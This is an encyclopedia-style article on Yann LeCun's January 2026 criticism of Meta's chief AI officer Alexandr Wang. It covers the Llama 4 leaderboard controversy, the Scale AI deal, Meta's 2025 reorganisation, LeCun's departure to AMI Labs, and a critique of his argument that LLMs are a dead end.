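# Yann LeCun's criticism of Alexandr Wang as Meta's chief AI officer

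## Meta's AI groups and the hiring of Alexandr Wang, 2013 to mid-2025

Yann LeCun, a French-born computer scientist, was for many years the chief AI scientist of Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. He criticised Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, in an interview that the Financial Times published on 2 January 2026. The Decoder reported in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that LeCun, who was leaving to start a company, called Wang "young" and "inexperienced", said that you don't tell a researcher what to do, and predicted that more people would leave Meta's AI groups. Wang was LeCun's manager at the time, at least on paper. LeCun had won computing's highest prize, while Wang, who was thirty-six years younger, had made a fortune supplying training data and had never worked as a researcher. Wang became LeCun's manager as a result of a reorganisation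 in the summer of 2025, which followed the disappointing launch of the Llama 4 models.

### FAIR, GenAI and the Llama models

LeCun made his name with convolutional neural networks, which he developed at AT&T Bell Labs from the late 1980s. Such a network slides small filters across an image and learns from examples which patterns the filters should pick out. LeCun's system read handwritten digits well enough that NCR built it into cheque-reading machines. According to *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025), these machines at one point handled 10 to 20 per cent of cheques in the United States. In 2019 LeCun received the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the research that made deep neural networks a standard part of computing.

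Facebook hired LeCun in December 2013 to found Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), a lab for long-term research. He founded it with Rob Fergus, a fellow professor at New York University. By 2025 LeCun was not the lab's director. Joelle Pineau had held that job for years, and Fergus returned from Google in May 2025 to take it over, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*. Before Wang arrived, LeCun already reported to a product executive, Meta's chief product officer Chris Cox.

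Llama, Meta's family of large language models (models trained mainly to predict the next piece of text), began at FAIR. A separate product group, the GenAI organisation under Ahmad Al-Dahle, built the later versions. Meta released Llama with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the model's parameters and run it. According to Smith, more than half of the people who wrote the first Llama paper left Meta within months of its publication. Former employees told Fortune in 2025 that FAIR had been "dying a slow death" while the company favoured its commercial teams.

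LeCun says he had almost no involvement in the language-model project after the first Llama. He also complains that the product teams passed over FAIR's newer ideas in favour of safe, proven ones. This account suits LeCun because it distances him from a failure, but it fits his public statements at the time. At a French technology conference in 2024, he said that understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning were things language models "basically cannot do", or do only superficially. It would have been strange for GenAI to take direction from someone who thought that about its product.

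### The Llama 4 benchmarks

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), presented Maverick as the best model in its class that could handle both text and images. Its evidence included a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard, for what Meta called "an experimental chat version" of Maverick.

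LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each AI model *i* a skill β<sub>i</sub>. The chance that *i* beats *j* is exp(β<sub>i</sub>) / (exp(β<sub>i</sub>) + exp(β<sub>j</sub>)). The published score is this skill, rescaled so that a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the votes.

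People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that it behaved differently from the version on the LMArena leaderboard. That version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons. It fell to fifth place, with 1307 points, under "style control", an adjustment that tries to remove the effect of length and formatting. LMArena then added the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

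The drop from 2nd to 32nd makes the released model look worse than it was. The Decoder noted that neighbours on the list often differ very little, and that some old models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the released Maverick 49 on an index of seven evaluations, a little ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page puts it 15th of 101 models at the time of release. Its main weakness was long documents. Meta advertised Scout as able to take in 10 million tokens (pieces of text) at once, but in a test of story comprehension at 120,000 tokens, Scout got 15.6 per cent right and Maverick 28.1, against 90.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Maverick was a decent open model and cheap to run, but Meta had advertised it as close to the best chatbot in the world.

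Meta faced two accusations that spring, only one of which has held up. The first was that it had switched versions of Llama 4. Meta told The Verge, a technology news site, that it experimented with all sorts of variants. heise online, in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, found the answer somewhat evasive, but granted that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. LMArena's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to please human voters, and announced a rule change, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2025)).

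A second, graver accusation came from an anonymous post whose writer claimed to have resigned over the matter. According to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the post alleged that Meta's leadership had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the model's training, which would have let the model see the test questions in advance. Al-Dahle replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* makes clear that he was denying the claim about test sets. He did not address which version Meta had entered on LMArena, so his denial does not contradict LeCun's later admission.

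At the end of April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had been privately testing 27 unnamed models on LMArena in March 2025, just before the release, plus another 16 on the site's board for vision models. Meta had not disclosed this; they found it in data they had collected from the site. Google had 10 on the main board over three months. LMArena allowed a few companies to test this way and publish only the score they liked. Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when the models are equally good, because every score contains some luck and the highest tends to be a lucky one. To test this on the live site, they entered the same model twice. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

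It is harder to say how much the private tests helped Meta. Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of the 27 variants, so it is only a guess that the experimental Maverick scored highest. They put the simulated gain at about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the same leaderboard. Related models also resemble each other, so picking the best of them benefits less from luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. Tuning the model to please voters probably did more for Maverick's rank than luck did.

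LeCun confirmed the broad charge in the January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, saying that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had raised its scores by running different models on different tests (quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*). His statement covers more than the LMArena episode, which involved a single leaderboard. Fortune (2026) likewise writes that Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores in particular areas. LeCun was a senior insider, but by his own account he had no real part in Llama 4, so he was speaking as a colleague rather than as someone who ran the tests.

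LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and that he then sidelined the whole GenAI organisation.

### The call, the memo and the Scale AI deal

Zuckerberg gave a milder account in October 2026, on a podcast where he and Wang described how they had come to work together. He said Llama 4 had left Meta unhappy with the direction of its work on models. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells the story. Soon after the Llama 4 release in April 2025, Zuckerberg began asking around for advice. Wang was in a staff meeting when he got a WhatsApp message asking if he had time for a call. Zuckerberg recalls that they spoke for about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent a long memo about what he would do in Zuckerberg's position.

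The memo's first principle was "talent density", meaning that building a leading model does not take many people, but they have to be very good. Its second was a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was ready to rebuild the team and wanted someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs. Two colleagues told this story together a year and a half later, in the month when Meta released a new flagship model, and their account is probably neater than the events were. The outline is still believable, because Zuckerberg promised staff a "small talent-dense effort" in a June 2025 memo. He also pursued alternatives to Wang. Meta had approached two start-ups, Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity AI, about buying them, and both had turned it down, according to Fortune (2025).

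Wang, born in January 1997, founded Scale AI with Lucy Guo in 2016, at 19, and left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after one year to run it. Scale hired many people to label data, at first by drawing boxes around pedestrians in street photographs so that self-driving cars could learn to recognise them. Its customers included General Motors and Toyota. When language models became popular, it began preparing the data that AI companies use to refine their models, and testing the refined models. Scale claimed to serve "every leading large language model". It also won military contracts. At 24, Wang was the world's youngest self-made billionaire, as Paoli (2025) notes in *Self-made billionaire college dropout Alexandr Wang signs $14.3 billion deal*.

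Meta and Scale announced their deal on 12 June 2025. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale, valuing it at about $29 billion, more than double its $13.8 billion valuation when it raised money the year before. Meta's shares carry no votes, and part of the money was to go to Scale's existing shareholders, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Scale stayed independent under an interim chief executive, Jason Droege. Wang moved to Meta with a few colleagues and kept a seat on Scale's board. O'Brien compares the deal with Microsoft's with Inflection AI and Google's with Character.AI, in which a large company hired a start-up's leaders without buying the start-up.

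Some reports give other figures for the price. *Meta in talks for Scale AI investment that could top $10 billion* (Carnevali, Ghaffary and colleagues, 2025), published four days before the announcement, gave a minimum for a deal still under negotiation. Some outlets round the final sum down to $14 billion. Others give $15 billion, as does *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'* (Small, 2026). That figure probably comes from Meta's accounts for the second quarter of 2025. According to a summary by VectorShift, the accounts show $15.1 billion of investments in companies without publicly traded shares, including the Scale stake.

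Wang had real qualifications for the recruiting job that Zuckerberg had in mind. He had founded Scale and run it for nine years, and he had sold to most of the laboratories that Meta was trying to catch. He knew what data they bought and how they tested their models. Meta also knew Scale's work first-hand. It was one of Scale's biggest clients, had invested in the company in 2024, and thanked it, among several dozen partners, at the end of the Llama 4 announcement.

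Wang had not trained a large model or run a research laboratory. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* credits him with "expertise in model training and evaluation", which seems to overstate his expertise in training. Scale supplied training data, which takes different skills from deciding what to build, which experiments should get scarce computing time, and when to abandon an approach. Wang has presented being an outsider as an advantage. "I believe there's a huge premium to naivete," he said on a podcast in 2023, about entering industries without knowing in detail what makes them hard.

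### Meta Superintelligence Labs

On 30 June 2025, Zuckerberg told staff in a memo, which Fortune printed in full, that all of Meta's AI work would go into one division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Its stated aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone", superintelligence being AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks. Wang became chief AI officer and head of the division. The post was new and separate from LeCun's as chief AI scientist, as Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs* notes.

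MSL took in FAIR and the existing Llama and AI product teams. Zuckerberg added a new laboratory, later known as TBD Lab, to develop the next generation of models and "get to the frontier in the next year or so". He was staffing it from outside Meta, and Wang ran it directly. Nat Friedman, an AI investor and former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, took charge of AI products and applied research. Some reports call Wang and Friedman co-leaders because the memo describes Friedman as partnering with Wang to lead MSL, but Zuckerberg gave only Wang the title of chief AI officer and the overall charge. The existing Llama effort had disappointed Zuckerberg, but it was to continue alongside the new laboratory, with versions 4.1 and 4.2 planned, so Meta had two model-building efforts for a while.

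The memo also named eleven recruits. Seven had worked at OpenAI, and most of the others came from Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. The recruits' expertise seems to address in advance the criticism that Wang knew no research. Jack Rae had led the technical work on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for Google's Gemini models. Trapit Bansal had pioneered the use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to make OpenAI's models reason in steps.

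Another of the eleven, Shengjia Zhao, became chief scientist of the superintelligence group in late July. Zhao had worked on the original ChatGPT and had been a key researcher on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao had co-founded the new lab and had been its lead scientist "from day one". Zhao had the experience that Wang lacked, but he reported to Wang, as Wagner (2025) explains in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*.

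Meta now had two chief scientists. Zhao was chief scientist of the group that was to build the company's most advanced models. LeCun remained chief scientist of FAIR, one unit inside the new division, and now reported to Wang too.

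## LeCun's last months at Meta, July to December 2025

LeCun's new reporting line to Wang is well documented. Smith reported it in November 2025, as did SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's exit highlights tensions in Meta's shifting AI strategy* (2025), and it follows from Zuckerberg's June memo. Its day-to-day effect is harder to establish. LeCun had stepped down as FAIR's director in 2018, according to the Associated Press (2025), so he did not lose a department to Wang. He still cared a great deal about how the lab worked, and within four months it had new publishing rules and fewer staff.

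### The publishing review and the October job cuts

In the autumn of 2025, The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* described a new rule requiring FAIR's research to pass an additional review before publication. The story relied on unnamed sources. Two described the rule, six said some FAIR members saw it as a restriction on their freedom, and two said LeCun had mused to colleagues in September that perhaps he should quit as FAIR's chief scientist. Meta was meanwhile pushing the lab to contribute to products and to spend less time sharing research that could help competitors.

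Meta replied that research was one of the main pillars of MSL and that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", as quoted in heise online's *FAIR: Meta is grumbling in the AI team*. Meta was denying a ban, but the report was about a review. A review can delay a paper or remove material from it without stopping publication, so both accounts may be true.

In a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, published as *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun argues that an advance nobody publishes is not research, because people inside a company easily fool themselves about an idea that no outsider has challenged. He says he has seen ideas rise through the hierarchy of industrial labs without anyone checking them. He adds that papers give scientists something to show for work that may take twenty years to reach a product, and that a company that forbids publishing will struggle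 to hire good people. LeCun accepts that secrecy makes sense for work close to a product, but Meta was pushing FAIR toward that kind of work, where his case for openness is weakest.

The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* attributes LeCun's thoughts of quitting partly to a second grievance, Shengjia Zhao's appointment as chief scientist of the superintelligence group. This is plausible, but it also comes from unnamed sources.

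Meta confirmed on 22 October 2025 that it was cutting roughly 600 AI jobs (Associated Press, *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs*, 2025). The cuts affected FAIR and the AI product and infrastructure teams. They did not affect TBD Lab, where many of the highly paid recruits worked, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). Wang wrote in a memo to staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and that each person would be "more load-bearing".

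Meta was not short of money. Fortune (2025) put the company's promised AI investment for the year at $72 billion, and Meta kept hiring for TBD Lab. Wang's reasoning matched the "talent density" principle in his spring memo to Zuckerberg. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that some of FAIR's senior directors lost their jobs. Two other groups also lost people, but Meta's leaders evidently thought that FAIR could manage with fewer researchers and that TBD Lab could not.

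### LeCun announces his exit

On 11 November 2025 the Financial Times, again citing unnamed sources, reported that LeCun had told colleagues he would leave within months to start a company, and that he was in early talks to raise money. LeCun confirmed the news on Wednesday 19 November, in a public post and a memo to staff that Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) describes. Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, dates the confirmation to 18 November, but Bloomberg and the Associated Press date it to that Wednesday. LeCun stayed at Meta until the end of the year.

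In a friendly public post, LeCun called the creation of FAIR his proudest non-technical achievement. He thanked Zuckerberg, Cox, Andrew Bosworth and Mike Schroepfer for supporting the lab and his research programme, according to exchange4media's *Yann LeCun to Exit Meta After 12-Year Tenure* (2025). Wang is not on that list. TMTPOST's *Turing Award Winner Yann LeCun to Leave Meta* reported that a Meta spokesperson thanked LeCun for "12 years of tremendous contributions" and looked forward to a partnership with his new company, AMI Labs. Meta did not invest in the company. In December LeCun named Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the French health-technology company Nabla, as chief executive and planned a headquarters in Paris. He told a conference that month that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized by the current models of generative AI".

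### Predicting words and predicting video

LeCun objects to what those models are trained to predict. Given the text so far, an LLM assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training minimises the sum, over all positions *t*, of −log p(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>), where x<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t*.

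Suppose the text begins "The bottle fell off the table and", and the model gives "broke" a probability of 0.6 and "bounced" 0.3. The penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, if the next word is "broke", and about 1.20 if it is "bounced". Although the next word is uncertain, the model only has to assign probabilities well across the possible words, which it can do because the list is finite.

LeCun worked on the same idea for video for at least ten years before it succeeded with text. He hoped that to predict what happens next in a video, a system would have to learn, for example, that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. Video turned out to be much harder than text because nobody knows how to compute a probability for every possible frame. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) retells two of his examples. When a camera pans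 across a room, the earlier frames do not determine what will come into view. When a bottle falls, anyone can predict that it will land and perhaps splash, but no one can predict every droplet.

A four-pixel version of the splash shows what goes wrong. Suppose one droplet is equally likely to land on any pixel in a strip of floor, so the next frame is (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) or (0,0,0,1). A model is trained to predict that frame by minimising squared error. Predicting a single pixel gives an error of 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, which averages 1.5. Predicting (¼,¼,¼,¼) gives an error of 0.75 every time. Training therefore favours a uniform grey strip, even though that frame never occurs.

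LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One neural network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers called a representation, and does the same for the part that is missing or still to come. Another network, the predictor, estimates the second representation from the first, so the system never has to generate the hidden pixels. If x is the visible part, y the hidden part, f the encoder and g the predictor, training minimises ‖g(f(x)) − f(y)‖².

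In the example, the encoder might learn to add up the four pixels. Every possible frame then has the same representation, 1, meaning "one droplet on the floor", so the predictor can get it exactly right. The representation leaves out the droplet's position, which nobody could have predicted. LeCun compares this with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature without specifying where each molecule is.

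The method can fail in a way that LeCun calls collapse. An encoder that returned 0 for every frame would also make prediction trivial, but it would be useless because its output would be the same for a splash and a dry floor. Training therefore needs something that makes the encoder keep as much information as it can. One common technique is to compute f(y) with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which training does not adjust directly.

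Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun, in an April 2026 lecture, defined a world model as a system that predicts the state of the world that would result from its current state and an imagined action: s<sub>t+1</sub> = P(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>). A robot with such a model could simulate sequences of actions and choose the one whose predicted result came closest to its goal. LeCun thinks people do much the same in unfamiliar situations.

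### The "dead end" argument

The New York Times put the words "dead end" in the headline of an interview with LeCun in January 2026, which NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarises. LeCun does not think LLMs are useless, and he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. His claim is that making LLMs bigger will not get them there, let alone to superintelligence. Put together from his talks and interviews, the argument runs roughly as follows:

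1. Human-level intelligence requires a good enough grasp of the physical world to foresee the results of one's own actions.
2. Text holds too little information about the physical world to supply that grasp.
3. The method that works for text, predicting the data in every detail, fails on video and other sensory data.
4. An LLM writes its answer one token after another without searching for the best one, so it cannot plan its way through situations that its training did not cover.
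5. So bigger LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence.

LeCun's evidence for premise 1 is mostly a list of things that machines cannot do. At the India AI Impact Summit in early 2026, he asked why AI systems could win mathematics Olympiads when there were no domestic robots, and no cars that could teach themselves to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can (French Tech Journal, *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit*). The gap is real, but superintelligence may not require closing it. A system that surpassed everyone at mathematics, programming and AI research but could not do housework would still change the world, and it might well design the missing robots. LeCun also dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks all intelligence is specialised, including human intelligence. If he is right, it isn't clear why superintelligence should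 require skill with physical objects in particular.

*杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026) sets out in full his calculation for premise 2. A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, close to all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, or roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, and would take a person about 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, for a total of about 115 terabytes. A small child has therefore taken in about as much raw data by eye as the largest models have from text.

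LeCun's arithmetic is right, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much can be learned from them. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier. LeCun concedes that video is redundant but thinks it still contains a lot of information about how the world works. Text, by contrast, is experience that people have already condensed. Children born blind grow up intelligent without any of the visual data he counts. This weakens his calculation more than his premise, because they still have touch and movement. LLMs also no longer learn from text alone, since developers convert images into tokens and include them in the training data.

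LeCun's answer to that last point is premise 3. He told Manyika that many people have tried cutting video into little squares and feeding them to a huge model as if they were words, and "it doesn't work that well". But the smear in the four-pixel example comes from asking for a single best guess. Diffusion models, which LeCun describes in the same conversation, learn to remove noise from an image step by step, and they can produce one sharp, possible future instead of an average of them all. On the four-pixel floor, such a model would draw one droplet, in a different place each time. LeCun could fairly say that it wastes effort on a detail that does not matter, but that is a weaker objection than saying it fails, and more computing power can make up for the wasted effort.

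There is some evidence that LeCun's own method, JEPA, learns more efficiently. In a study by his team at Meta, reported by The Decoder, a version trained on video called V-JEPA understood physics much better than LLMs that also handle images, such as Gemini and Qwen, and needed far less training data. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that comparison, so it provides little evidence about current models.

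Premise 4 is the most outdated, and LeCun qualifies it himself. "There's no search in a pure LLM," he told Manyika, but some systems generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to pick the best. He concedes that this is a very primitive form of search, but says such systems "are no longer pure LLMs". He may be right, but the leading companies stopped relying on pure LLMs some time ago. If every addition that overcomes a limit turns the system into something else, no such addition can disprove his claim about LLMs, but the claim no longer applies to what OpenAI or Anthropic are building.

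He also has a more practical worry. Experts have to supply good answers for retraining, but they will always miss many rare questions, and on those a system that seemed brilliant suddenly looks stupid. He says programs and mathematical proofs are an exception, because a machine can run or check them and so rate its own work.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics then became the hardest test of the argument. In early August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One of them was about how fast certain Ramsey numbers grow. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote that he had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime. He also rejected the idea that LLMs are good only at finding counterexamples. In September an internal OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium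 Prize problems by proving that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

Reasoning no longer belongs on LeCun's 2024 list of things language models basically cannot do, and planning's place on it is doubtful, at least within mathematics. The proofs are also hard to reconcile with his remark at the summit in India that LLMs "are mostly information retrieval systems". By 12 October, at an event in Seoul, he had added a very large exception. He said there that current AI replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

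LeCun argues that LLMs excel at predictable sequences, such as code and mathematics, but that most real-world information is far less predictable, as Nam (2026) reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. This explains the new proofs poorly, because if their steps had been predictable in any ordinary sense, someone would have found them decades ago.

Jay Kruer, a programmer who remains sceptical of LLMs, has a better explanation. In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, Kruer (2026) calls pure mathematics the best possible case for AI agents, because a theorem's statement already specifies the task exactly and the proof checker Lean can verify the result. In most other fields, an expert would first have to write such a specification, which is slow and expensive, and few experts know how. This explanation fits LeCun's own remark about outputs that a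 machine can check. It also allows for much more progress than "dead end" suggests, because agents are limited by what people can specify and check, and people can work on extending that.

Another defence is that the ideas were originally human. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had just announced a related result with Levent Alpöge, gave considerable credit to earlier ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, as Guillen (2026) notes in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's but denied that their work had influenced it, according to Scientific American. Human mathematicians also build on one another's ideas, so relying on earlier ideas does not turn a proof into retrieval.

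The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has lost patience with people who respond to each new result by naming something AI has not done yet, which he calls a "neverending shell game" in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. He does not mention LeCun there, and the charge fits LeCun only in part, because LeCun has changed his standard for reasoning but not for the physical world. LeCun was asking for domestic robots before the proofs appeared, and he was still asking for them in October, when he granted that AI can prove theorems but said that robots struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do untrained, as Jo (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*.

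As of December 2026, the argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one LeCun draws. Premises 2 and 3 give some reason to think that LLM-based systems may still fail to master the physical world, but little reason to think that they cannot reach superhuman ability in fields where a machine can check the work. LeCun has not narrowed his claim that far. In an interview that 杨 reported on 30 November, he repeated that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. Hardly any leading developer now trains on text alone, so this claim doesn't settle much even if it is true.

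LeCun's own approach has not yet produced anything comparable to the proofs, and he has not promised that it would by now. He has said that world models may take about a decade to mature. In the lecture at Brown, he said that within five years people might at best be convinced that they were on a good path. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic of LLMs, welcomes the attempt but doubts that LeCun is building world models in the right way.

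The two camps may also come to share methods. In October the AMI Labs researcher Quentin Garrido proposed that factory robots combine a world model, which predicts the results of actions, with a faster model that chooses the movements. According to 김 (2026), in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*, he cited a study in which robots succeeded at 70 per cent of their tasks. The faster model is a vision-language-action model, a type that usually starts from an LLM.

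### Why LeCun left

LeCun gave his fullest public account of the decision in July 2026, at a conference in Paris that The Next Web covered. He said that Zuckerberg and Meta's technology chief had supported his research, but that through 2025 the company concentrated on catching up on LLMs because it believed scale alone would deliver human-level AI. His commercial reason was that the first uses of world models will be industrial, such as running factories and engines, and that Meta has no interest in selling process control.

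LeCun already gave the commercial reason in his November 2025 post, where he wrote that many uses of his research lay outside Meta's business. This doesn't explain the timing very well, because Meta had paid for FAIR's long-term research for twelve years, much of it with no product in view. But it helps explain why he started a company instead of going back to his professorship at New York University, which he had never given up.

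LeCun's disagreement with Meta about LLMs was also real, but he had been saying much the same in public in 2024 and had stayed. In 2025, Meta left less room for people who disagreed. According to the unnamed sources, he was thinking about quitting in September, after the reorganisation, Zhao's promotion and the new review, but before the job cuts. If they are right, the cuts cannot be why he first considered leaving, though they may have settled his decision. The warm tone of the November post is weak evidence that relations were good, because LeCun was still a Meta employee when he wrote it and the terms of the partnership were not yet final. By January, when he had left, he was openly objecting to being told what to do.

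LeCun's remarks to Manyika suggest that he would not separate the scientific reason for leaving from the political one. He said he learned at Bell Labs that a research lab should hire the best people, point them in a good direction and get out of their way, because scientists under too much influence produce only the results that everyone expected. Manyika asked whether the same would hold for very capable AI systems. LeCun answered that it would only if the main ideas were already in place and the rest was scaling and engineering, which he does not believe. By his account, Meta's leaders largely did believe it in 2025. A company that thinks it has the right approach has good reason to direct its researchers and keep their results from competitors. The disagreement about LLMs probably explains what LeCun wanted to do next, and the loss of freedom at FAIR probably explains why he left in 2025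 and not years earlier.

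## What LeCun said about Wang in January 2026

In his January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, LeCun made separate remarks about Wang's experience, being told what to do, the researchers Meta had hired, and people leaving. Many reports combined these into the accusation that an inexperienced boss was driving Meta's researchers away. LeCun may well believe that, but none of the remarks that other outlets quoted amounts to that accusation.

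### "Young" and "inexperienced"

LeCun called Wang "young" and "inexperienced", but his longer remark was more specific and kinder. Business Insider's *Yann LeCun calls Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'* quotes him as saying that Wang "learns fast, he knows what he doesn't know", and then that there is "no experience with research or how you practice research", or of "what would be attractive or repulsive to a researcher". Business Insider and The Decoder both print an ellipsis between the praise and the criticism, so he may have said something in between that neither quoted. Wang turned 29 in January 2026, so some reports give his age as 28 and others as 29.

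LeCun was talking about Wang's experience of research, not of running a company, which Wang had done for nine years at Scale AI. *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'* (Ngo, 2026) reports that LeCun said Wang does not "yet" have enough practical research experience. Benzinga's *Former Meta Scientist Says Mark Zuckerberg's New AI Chief Is 'Young'* also uses the word "yet". The word is not in LeCun's quoted remarks, though "learns fast" suggests that he thought Wang could improve.

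Wang's youth is a weak objection by itself. LeCun was 28 when he joined Bell Labs and began the work that made him famous, and Zuckerberg was 19 when he launched Facebook. A 28-year-old can't have decades of experience, but calling Wang "inexperienced" already makes that point.

Others had doubted Wang's background long before the interview. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) called the plan for a lab under Wang a bold bid, but "far from a slam dunk". Landymore notes in *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit* that people asked from the start whether Wang had the background to build very large models. LeCun added the point about what researchers like and dislike. It was public knowledge that Wang had never trained a large model, but LeCun could claim to know what Wang was missing because he had spent twelve years attracting researchers to FAIR.

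Taken literally, "no experience with research" is slightly too strong. Wang is a senior author on *Humanity's Last Exam* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a test for AI models built from very hard questions contributed by hundreds of experts. He also helped write a policy paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues that rival states will sabotage any country's attempt to dominate AI alone, and that the threat of sabotage deters such attempts much as nuclear weapons deter nuclear attack. But the head of a company can be named as an author on a test or a policy paper without ever having had to choose the next experiment or abandon an idea after a year's work. LeCun's phrase "how you practice research" seems to mean that kind of experience, and there is no sign that Wang had it.

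### The objection to reporting to Wang

Landymore reports that when the interviewer brought up Wang, LeCun's new boss, LeCun first answered that "the average age of a Facebook engineer at the time was 27" and that he was twice that age. He must have meant 2013, when he joined the company at 53. The interviewer pointed out that those engineers hadn't been telling him what to do. "Alex isn't telling me what to do either," LeCun replied. He added that you don't tell a researcher what to do, and certainly not "a researcher like me".

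Business Insider, Ngo and Benzinga all understood LeCun to mean that Wang was briefly his boss but did not direct his work. Landymore writes that LeCun "was now taking orders from Wang", but soon afterwards quotes LeCun's denial. Windows Central's *Former Chief AI Scientist calls Meta's Alexandr Wang "young and inexperienced"* also prints the denial.

If Wang gave no orders, perhaps LeCun objected to ranking below him. The words "like me" suggest this, because a rule that nobody directs researchers would already cover LeCun, so he was also saying that his own standing made being directed worse. He probably mentioned 27-year-olds to show that he had always got on with younger colleagues, but working alongside people half his age is different from reporting to one of them.

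Rank can't be the whole explanation, though. Smith reported that before Wang, LeCun answered to Chris Cox, who was more than twenty years younger than LeCun and had no research career either. LeCun still thanked Cox when he left Meta. Evidently he could accept a younger boss who wasn't a researcher, provided that boss left FAIR alone.

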